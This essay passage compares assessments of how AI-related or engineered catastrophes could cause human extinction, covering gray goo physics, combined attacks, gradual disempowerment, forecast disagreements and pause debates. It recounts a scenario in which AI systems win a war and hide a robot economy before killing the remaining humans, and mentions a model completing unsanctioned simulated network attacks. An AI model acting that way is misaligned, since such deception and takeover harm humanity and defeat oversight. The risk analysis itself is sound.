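### Testing self-replicating nanomachines

The engineer Eric Drexler warned in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* of machines about the size of bacteria that could build copies of themselves from whatever they found around them. If they could feed on living things, he thought, they might spread like pollen and reduce all life on Earth to dust within days. This became known as the "gray goo problem".

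Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, tried to work out how fast this could happen. "Ecophagy" means eating the environment. Robert Freitas worked at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company. He estimated that the smallest possible machine of this kind would contain about 70 million atoms and need at least 100 seconds to copy itself, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria. If each machine finishes a copy before that copy starts work, their total mass after time *t* is

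*M*(*t*) = *M*₀ × 2^(*t*/*τ*)

where *M*₀ is the starting mass and *τ* the copying time. All living things together weigh about 5,000 billion tonnes, and Freitas estimated that they contain enough carbon for 1,200 billion tonnes of machines. One machine would reach that mass after 109 doublings, which would take about three hours.

The machines could not spread that fast from a single place, because the wind would take about a month to carry them across the Earth. An attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut this to 40 minutes. A shortage of sulphur might also make copying up to 41 times slower, at least with the designs Freitas considered.

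He found a stricter limit in waste heat. Freitas assumed that building each kilogram of machines would release about 100 megajoules. For the mass of all living things, that comes to

5 × 10¹⁵ kg × 10⁸ J/kg = 5 × 10²³ J

In his simple model, an Earth 4°C warmer would radiate an extra 10¹⁶ watts into space, about 500 times the rate at which people use energy. Getting rid of the heat at that rate would take about 20 months. If the machines worked faster, the planet would become hotter and people would notice sooner.

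This limit would not by itself keep anyone alive. By the same calculation, machines that finished in about 12 days would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, killing everyone. The heat would help only if people noticed it early and had a way to destroy the machines.

The 20-month estimate also depends heavily on the machines' efficiency. Drexler thought they might in theory release only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, a thousandth of Freitas's figure. The process could then finish in about 14 hours with the same 4°C of warming. Freitas replied that nobody had a design that efficient. He doubted that early machines would do much better than plants and other organisms, which use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they capture, even after billions of years of evolution.

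Freitas's figures suggest that, even without better machines, all life could be destroyed in less than 20 months. A kilogram of wood contains only about 19 megajoules, so machines that ran on biomass would have to burn several kilograms of plants to build one kilogram of machines. All living things together contain about 10²³ joules, which the machines could release in about four months without warming the planet by more than 4°C. This would destroy all life, though less of it would be turned into machines than in the 20-month scenario.

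A variation that Freitas called "gray dust" would leave less time to respond. These machines would float in the air and copy themselves, using carbon from the air and energy from sunlight, until they blocked the sun. If people first noticed when the sky had dimmed by 1%, they would have about three and a half hours before it went dark. Freitas thought that better versions of the dust counters in computer-chip factories might detect the machines much earlier.

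He concluded that with careful monitoring, people could detect every case he examined in time to respond. He recommended watching the Earth continuously with infrared satellites, researching defences and banning experiments with machines that could forage and copy themselves. To defend against a hidden attack, he considered using 10²¹ tiny robots to inspect nearly every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year.

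Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had often lacked them, but objected to his proposed defence, which relied on machines that could check every cell on the planet. Finney thought this would be one of the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and that gray goo could have destroyed the world ten times over before anyone built it. Freitas had assumed that the defenders would have these advanced machines, but that the attackers' machines would be less efficient than green plants. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, agreed. McCluskey (2000), in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, also questioned whether waste heat would hold gray goo back.

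Bradbury (2000), also in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, defended the conclusion by pointing out that existing sensors could find very small hot spots. Governments could also launch infrared space telescopes and point them at the Earth. This answers the objection about detection, but it doesn't show that people could destroy the machines once they had found them. In their 2004 book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Ralph Merkle wrote that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

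Nobody has yet built a machine like the ones Drexler described, and the calculation doesn't show whether anyone will. But it rests on assumptions that chemists and engineers can check, above all the energy needed for each kilogram. Freitas also thought the machines were very unlikely to arise by accident, because designing them would take a long, deliberate effort. If he is right, the main obstacle is knowledge, so an AI that was much better than people at design could make a bigger difference here than with greenhouse gases, which companies already know how to make.

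### Combining the means

RAND's team conceded that an attacker could combine technologies. In its example, quoted by The Sociable, a pathogen might not need to kill more than 99% of people if it were paired with nuclear strikes on the survivors.

If one cause kills a share *m*₁ of *N* people, and a second kills a share *m*₂ of those who remain, the number of survivors is

*N* × (1 − *m*₁) × (1 − *m*₂)

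If one cause killed 99% of humanity and a second killed 99% of the survivors, 830,000 people would be left. A third that was equally deadly would leave 8,300. More would survive if the causes missed the same remote places. If 0.1% of humanity lived where neither a pathogen nor a nuclear attack could reach them, 8.3 million people would survive both.

RAND's example also has a targeting problem. If the 83 million survivors of such a pathogen lived in groups of 10,000, there would be 8,300 groups, which is fewer than the world's 12,187 warheads but more than twice the number deployed. The attacker would have to find every group and launch the weapons after most of the people who maintain them had died.

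Some combinations of causes would be deadlier than a single cause because one would reach people the other missed. For example, extreme heating would affect a village that had kept out a disease. In other combinations, one cause would weaken another. Soot from a nuclear war would cool the planet for years, counteracting the heating from greenhouse gases, and the war might destroy the factories that made the gases.

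Combining methods therefore makes extinction easier to cause than RAND's separate assessments suggest, but probably not by as much as simple multiplication would suggest. An attacker would also have to prepare and hide each additional method.

### Losing power slowly

Extinction might also follow a long decline in human power, without an attack or a sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over the economy, politics and culture even if AI improved only step by step. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI could fill most of these roles, governments and companies would have less reason to care what people wanted.

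*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one pathway in which capable AI comes into wide use and displaces people from their jobs until they can no longer afford what they need to survive. Because no single machine or event causes the harm, preventing it would depend in large part on managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are still met.

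People could lose their wages without starving. Food and other essentials at $2 a day for 8.3 billion people would cost about $6 trillion a year, roughly 5% of current world output. In an economy 100 times larger, the share would be about 0.05%. Whoever controlled that economy could easily afford to keep everyone alive, and many subsistence farmers hardly depend on wages even today. People would therefore starve only if those in control chose not to feed them and also kept them from growing their own food.

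The more direct result would be people losing control of their future, perhaps permanently, which Kulveit and colleagues call an existential catastrophe. Even that is far from certain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume technological progress continues without interruption while people lose power. People who were losing their jobs and influence might well interrupt it through elections, strikes or sabotage while they still could.

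Humanity could also dwindle without anyone dying early. If each generation were half the size of the one before, the population would fall from 8.3 billion to 5,000 in about 21 generations, or roughly 600 years. People could start having more children at any point during those centuries, so a low birth rate is much more dangerous if they have lost the power or the wish to do so.

### Five stories about how nearly everyone could die

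Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* for people who hear warnings of extinction and ask how it could happen. They define "omnicide" as an event that kills all or almost all humans, and exclude extinction through falling birth rates. They classify these events by whether somebody intended to kill and, if so, whether that was a state, another institution, a small group of individuals or an AI. They illustrate each case with a story.

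| Who intends to kill | What happens | Who dies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots take over work and politics, then cover farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure | Most of the remaining humans |
| States | Automated drone fleets respond to each border violation with a larger attack | Almost everyone |
| Institutions | A robotics company fighting governments releases pathogens but keeps a vaccine for its staff | Most people |
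| Individuals | Small groups rehearse a worldwide attack in simulations, then carry it out | Most people or everyone |
| AI | AI systems win a war, rule the survivors and later use them as raw material | Everyone |

Only the last story clearly ends in extinction. A war that killed "almost everyone" could leave millions alive. In the story about the robotics company, enough vaccinated employees might survive to keep the population above the threshold of 5,000 people. The other stories describe global catastrophes that might still lead to extinction if the survivors could not recover.

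As Critch and Tsimerman say, the categories cover every possible omnicide, because either somebody intended to kill or nobody did. Even a weapon nobody has invented yet would fit one of them, which is an advantage over RAND's list. But the categories are complete only because they don't specify a physical method. The stories describe methods, but Critch and Tsimerman don't calculate whether those methods would work.

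Their idea of intent is also broader than RAND's, because they count a killing as intentional even when somebody meant to kill only some people and nearly everyone died as a result. In the stories about states and institutions, the attackers want to defeat an enemy or protect themselves, and nobody wants humanity to end. Even the AI systems in the last story kill the remaining humans to get the material. Only the small groups of individuals set out to kill everyone. If stories like the others are possible, a government that watched only for an AI trying to cause extinction would miss most of them.

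The AI story reaches extinction partly because its AI systems wait until they no longer need humans before trying to kill everyone. They first win a war with the help of human allies, then keep the survivors comfortable and entertained while secretly building an economy run by robots.

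## Why assessments disagree, and what feasibility says about risk

RAND found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. In October 2026, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* named nuclear conflict as one of only two threats that could end humanity by 2100. The arsenals had hardly changed in the 17 months between the two reports, and no nuclear winter model predicts that everyone would die, so the verdicts differ mainly because the two groups asked different questions.

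### Five assessments compared

An earlier report by a different RAND team, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), considered AI as a threat to the species. It reviewed research on six hazards for the US Department of Homeland Security and listed the most serious consequences each could have.

Two other assessments give probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists spent months trying to persuade one another and estimated the chance of extinction by 2100. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chances of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

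In the tournament column, the first figure is the superforecasters' median and the second is the median of specialists in that field.

| Threat | RAND, 2025 | RAND, 2024 | Lancet Commission, 2026 | Tournament, 2022 | Ord, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | Could end in extinction | Could end in extinction | 0.07%, 0.55% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pathogens | Not ruled out | Part of pandemics, extinction not named | Could end in extinction if AI helps to make them | 0.01%, 1% | 1 in 30 |
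| Ordinary climate change | Not an extinction threat | Extinction not named | Major catastrophe | No forecast | 1 in 1,000 |
| Deliberate heating with strong gases | True extinction threat | Not one of the six hazards | Not listed | No forecast | No separate estimate |
| AI | A possible cause of the others | Disempowerment, and worse versions of other hazards | Could end in extinction | 0.38%, 3% | 1 in 10 |

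RAND's two reports reach nearly opposite conclusions about nuclear war and pandemics. Willis's team named extinction as a possible result of nuclear war and of a large asteroid impact, but not of pandemics or AI. Vermeer's team was least worried about nuclear weapons and could not rule out pathogens. However, Willis's team was summarising other researchers' work on nuclear war as a whole, including possible severe ecological damage, while Vermeer's team was testing whether an AI could cause human extinction.

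The probabilities are even further apart. Ord's figure for engineered pathogens is more than 300 times the superforecasters'. Individual estimates for AI vary just as widely. Axios reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers every such figure a wild guess.

### How the Lancet Commission sorted its threats

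The commission had 35 members, according to NDTV's *AI, Nuclear War, Bioweapons May Trigger End Of Humanity By 2100*. Hindustan Times' *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100* describes how they sorted hundreds of threats into a four-level pyramid. Nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI are at the top, as threats that could lead to extinction. Below them are 15 "major catastrophic threats", including climate change, smoking, income inequality and natural pandemics. The two lowest levels cover other major risks and the wider landscape of threats.

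World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* describes how the commission used disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs) to compare problems as different as smoking and war. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For each threat, the commission estimated how many more DALYs would be lost between 2025 and 2100 in a plausible worst scenario than in a plausible best one. That difference is the loss that policy could prevent. A threat belongs on the second level if the difference is more than a billion DALYs.

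For example, the commission estimated that limiting global warming to about 1.8°C instead of 4.4°C would save 1.89 billion healthy years. It put the loss from a collapse in international health aid at up to 1.5 billion.

The top level works differently, because a threat belongs there if it has the potential to cause extinction. A rough calculation shows how far this can depart from the DALY measure. If everyone alive today died and lost 40 healthy years on average, the total loss would be

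8.3 billion × 40 = 332 billion DALYs

A 0.3% chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of a billion DALYs, enough to reach the second level. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.07%, which would mean an expected loss of only about a quarter of a billion. Nuclear war could still pass the threshold easily, because wars that leave survivors would also take away many healthy years of life. But a threat can reach the top of the pyramid even if its expected loss from extinction is smaller than the loss from smoking.

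The pyramid is therefore not a ranking of probabilities. The likelihood of both top threats "remains low", according to an editorial published with the report and quoted in Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*.

The commission bases its concern about nuclear war partly on 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. It also warns that famine would reach every region of the world. The close calls are good evidence that a war could start, and the famine shows how it could become a global catastrophe, but neither shows that everyone would die. The commission's standard, "potential", is low enough to include nuclear war because nobody can completely exclude extinction. RAND's team, by contrast, looked for a plausible way for extinction to happen.

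### Different endpoints and deadlines

Ord's estimate for AI is 1 in 10 and the tournament specialists' is 3%, partly because they were estimating different things. Ord included any permanent loss of humanity's prospects, while the specialists estimated only extinction, which the tournament defined as a fall to fewer than 5,000 people.

The deadlines also differ. Ord's estimate covers a hundred years, and the tournament's covered the 78 years to 2100. If Ord's risk were spread evenly over the century, the chance within 78 years would be

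1 − 0.9^0.78 ≈ 7.9%

If half of these catastrophes ended in extinction, which is an invented share, the chance of extinction would be about 4%. That is close to the specialists' estimate but about ten times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Ord and the specialists may therefore agree more than it appears from their headline figures, but the superforecasters seem to disagree substantially with both.

The law that mandated the study also required Willis's team to consider whether each risk would change in the next ten years. Ord's risk estimate, spread evenly, would amount to about 1% in a decade. A feasibility study doesn't need a deadline, since it can examine what an AI with certain capabilities could do whenever someone builds one. A pathway could therefore be feasible and still have no chance of happening before 2100.

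The choice of endpoint can change which threat looks worse. Forecasters in the tournament also estimated the chance of a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The last column below shows the chance of extinction divided by the chance of a catastrophe. This ratio is only a rough guide because the figures are medians of separate forecasts.

| Group | Threat | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Share of catastrophes that end in extinction |
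|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Nuclear war | 4% | 0.07% | 1 in 54 |
| Superforecasters | AI | 2.1% | 0.38% | 1 in 6 |
| Specialists | Nuclear war | 8% | 0.55% | 1 in 15 |
| Specialists | AI | 12% | 3% | 1 in 4 |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. According to Axios, LeCun considers AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which fits the first half of this pattern. He could be right even if AI were the greater extinction threat, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors.

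Both groups apparently thought a catastrophe caused by AI would be unusually hard to survive. This makes sense if they were imagining an AI that keeps looking for survivors. But the last column covers the step researchers understand least. Willis's team had low confidence in its understanding of how a catastrophe leads to collapse or extinction. It also warned that low confidence in an outcome does not make it improbable.

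### Assumed intent

Willis's team didn't make probabilities central to its assessment, partly because the evidence was too thin. For example, published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century ran from negligible to more than 80%. The six hazards also work so differently that the team thought a comparison by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

Vermeer's team went further and assumed that an AI would try to kill everyone. The forecasters and Ord had to allow for the possibility that nobody ever tries. The risk is the chance that a pathway starts, for whatever reason, multiplied by the chance that it then ends in extinction. Uncertainty about whether a pathway starts can easily reverse a ranking based on how likely it is to end in extinction, as in this example with invented numbers.

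| Pathway | Chance of extinction once started | Chance of a start this century | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong greenhouse gases | 10% | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 0.01% | 1 in 100 to 1 in 2 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 20,000 |

On feasibility alone, the gases rank first by a wide margin. But if the chance of each of the three starting is at the low end, the gases pose a tenth of the risk that either of the others does. Nuclear war ranks higher by risk than by feasibility because it can start without anyone wanting extinction, whereas nobody would make hundreds of megatons of greenhouse gas by accident. The commission's list of possible causes of nuclear war, as quoted by Common Dreams, includes an international crisis, an accidental detonation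 and terrorism.

The calculation treats the chance that a method is used as unrelated to its feasibility. But an attacker who wanted extinction would probably choose the method most likely to work. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that such an attacker appears this century. If the attacker chose the gases, the risk of extinction would be 1 in 10,000. If governments made the gases impossible to produce and the attacker turned to pathogens instead, the risk would fall by 90%, to 1 in 100,000.

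So ranking pathways by feasibility is reasonable for defending against a deliberate attacker, but it is a poor guide to the total risk because much of that risk may come from people who never meant to kill everyone.

### Where to count an AI-designed pathogen

One assessor might count extinction from an AI-designed pathogen as an AI risk, while another might count it as a biological risk. Suppose that the risk of extinction this century is 1% from pathogens made without AI, 2% from pathogens designed with AI, and 1% from AI by other means, and that only one of these can happen. Assessors could then report the same risks in three different ways.

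| Where AI-designed pathogens count | Biological risk | AI risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under biology only | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Under AI only | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Under both | 3% | 3% | 6% |

The first assessor would call biology the greater threat and the second would choose AI, even though they agree about every event. The third would overstate the total by half.

The Lancet Commission classes bioweapons made with AI as an AI threat and places natural pandemics one level below. None of its 17 leading threats covers a pathogen engineered without AI. This is a strange gap, because governments ran biological weapons programmes long before AI could help them. Willis's team put engineered pathogens under pandemics and also listed pandemics among the risks that AI could make worse.

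The same problem arises with nuclear weapons. The commission lists autonomous nuclear weapons among the malicious uses of AI, and "AI deployment of nuclear weapons" among the ways a nuclear war could start. Its label for the AI threat is also misleading, because "malicious use" includes loss of control over an AI that develops harmful goals of its own, which could happen without any malicious person being involved.

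Double counting matters when an assessor adds up risks or compares the benefits of different policies, but it does little harm in a simple list of dangers. In the example above, a policy that halved every biological risk would remove 1.5 percentage points, and so would a policy that halved every AI risk. A government that added the two benefits would expect to remove 3 points, but the policies together would remove 2.5 because both reduce the danger from AI-designed pathogens.

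### What scenarios and failed searches can prove

A scenario in which every step works shows that extinction is possible, but not that it is likely. A detailed scenario can still be extremely improbable, because each added detail is another thing that has to happen. RAND's greenhouse gas scenario is the clearest example, since somebody would have to want extinction, expand an industry about a thousandfold and avoid being stopped for years.

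How much a failed search proves depends on how likely it was to succeed if there was something to find. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that some workable route exists, and that a team would have a 60% chance of finding it. If the team finds nothing, the chance that a route exists falls to

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

If the team had only a 10% chance of finding a route, the figure would be 47%, so the search would have barely changed it. Critics who worry about an unknown weapon will think that Vermeer's team had almost no chance of finding the route they fear, and on their assumptions they are right not to be reassured by the search.

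However, the nuclear result is stronger than a failure to find a plan that would cause extinction. If people would probably survive even a launch of every warhead, then no plan that relies only on today's warheads is likely to cause extinction, including plans nobody has thought of. There is no comparable upper limit on the harm pathogens could do.

Upper limits are useful only while they last, and physical limits last longest. A tonne of a given gas can trap only so much heat, and even an unknown machine must shed its waste heat. The number of warheads limits the damage a nuclear war could do today, but governments could build more within a few years. Engineering limits may disappear without anyone deciding to remove them. Robots can't yet maintain a power grid, and chips wear out and need factories to replace them, but many companies are working on better robots.

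Some of these limits are already changing. GPT-6 Astra completed unsanctioned attacks in simulated networks far more often than an earlier OpenAI model. Claims that extinction is infeasible because AI can't yet do something therefore need to be dated and rechecked, while claims that depend on the number of warheads need rechecking only when the arsenals change.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

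Even a claim based on physics can be wrong because the people who made it misunderstood the physics. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this means for very small risks. A calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is sound. The argument may rest on a false theory, a poor model or a mistake in the arithmetic. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

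P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The first part is the risk if the analysis is right, and the second is the risk if it is wrong. When the first part is tiny, the second can be much larger.

Suppose an analysis finds that a large nuclear war would have a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of extinction is 1 in 100. Then

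P(*X*) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The real risk would be about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it would come from the possibility of a serious flaw in the calculation. A more precise calculation that cut the calculated figure to one in a billion would therefore hardly change the real risk. Reducing the chance of a serious flaw from 1% to 0.1% would cut the real risk by about 90%.

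Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg cite the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test as one example. The bomb's designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add nothing to the explosion. They were among the world's best-informed people on the subject and had strong reasons to get it right.

The same formula can also make an alarming analysis less alarming. Take the claim that a few hundred megatons of strong gases would leave nowhere for people to live, which holds only if there is a strong climate feedback that scientists haven't confirmed. Suppose that there is a 30% chance that RAND's analysis is sound, that extinction would be certain if it is, and that there is a 5% chance of extinction if it isn't. The chance that such a release would kill everyone would be

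1 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 ≈ 34%

This is still a terrible risk, but it is a long way from certainty.

No analysis is perfect, so this argument could easily be misused to dismiss any reassuring result. P(*X* | not *A*), the probability of disaster if the analysis fails, is difficult to estimate. In that case, people should return to what they would have believed without the analysis, which is rarely that disaster is certain. A critic who found an error in the soot calculations would still have to explain how the last billion people would die.

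Independent arguments help more than greater precision. If two analyses each had a 1% chance of a serious flaw and their flaws were unrelated, both would be flawed only once in 10,000 cases. But researchers read the same papers and often use the same models, so their mistakes tend to be related. RAND's conclusion about nuclear weapons is somewhat protected from this problem because it relies on the number of warheads, the area they could contaminate and a comparison with the asteroid. A single mistake is unlikely to undermine all three.

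### Safeguards or a halt

Vermeer argues in Scientific American that the possibility of extinction doesn't justify stopping AI development. In his view, shutting AI down would make sense only if people cared little about its benefits, and they care a great deal. He instead favors reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the strongest greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and doing more research on AI safety. These measures would also reduce smaller but more certain harms.

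Barnett and Scher reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They think the default course of AI development has an "unacceptably high likelihood" of leading to extinction. They find the risk acceptable in only one of the futures they compare, where countries build the ability to shut down dangerous AI work and then use it. They want the United States to prepare for international agreements that would make this possible. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* cites an earlier public argument for a pause, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to "pause giant AI experiments" and asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization".

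Vermeer's argument has a gap. People can care a great deal about the benefits of AI and still want to wait for them if the danger is large enough. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine and safer transport, and a ten-year halt would delay this. The halt would cost 10 million lives. To save as many people on average, it would have to reduce the risk of extinction by

10 million / 8.3 billion ≈ 0.12%

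The superforecasters put the total risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%, so the halt would have to remove almost a third of it. If the risk is 3%, as the specialists estimate, the halt would have to remove a twenty-fifth. Ord's 10% includes outcomes other than extinction, but even if only half of it were extinction, removing a fortieth of the extinction risk would be enough. People who also count the generations who would never be born would accept a halt for a much smaller reduction, while those who expect other countries to ignore the halt would doubt that it could reduce the risk at all.

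The choice therefore depends on probabilities, which Vermeer's team deliberately didn't estimate. His feasibility study can't support his judgement that people shouldn't give up AI's benefits to avoid "a potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". Because the risk is uncertain, it could be higher than expected as well as lower.

Precaution isn't a simple answer either. A rule against anything that could possibly cause extinction would forbid a great deal, because possibility is a low standard. It might also forbid halting AI development, if AI could have prevented a pandemic. Barnett and Scher avoid this problem by claiming that extinction is likely, not just possible. But they then need evidence that it is likely, which a feasibility study can't provide.

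Willis and colleagues at RAND list a pause "until safety protocols are established" among the possible ways to make an AI disaster less likely, along with developing safe and trustworthy systems. They also say that people should weigh the harm AI might do against its benefits, and they quote a warning that it would be perverse if studying possible catastrophes drew attention away from the ones already happening.

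A feasibility study is more useful for choosing safeguards. If a pathway needs a particular gas or a particular laboratory, a government can restrict it without knowing the odds. Many of these measures cost little compared with a halt, and they work against human attackers too. This approach has limits, as the list of hazards in the 2024 study shows. Willis's team could suggest ways to respond to and recover from nuclear war and pandemics, such as stockpiling food and developing medicines faster. For AI, the team entered "not applicable", because nobody knows enough about the pathways and outcomes.

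Safeguards on known technologies would do little against an AI that took control first or invented a weapon nobody had listed. The best argument for a halt is that it doesn't require anyone to predict the weapon. People who think most of the danger lies in the three technologies RAND studied have good reason to prefer safeguards, but those who think most of it lies elsewhere will find safeguards inadequate even if they accept all of RAND's calculations.

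Governments can act before settling this. Barnett and Scher want countries to build the ability to halt dangerous AI work, which is a smaller step than halting it now. Willis's team similarly recommends keeping the ability to modify or roll back AI systems that cause harm. Either ability would require resources even if never used, but it would let a government stop later if the evidence became more worrying.
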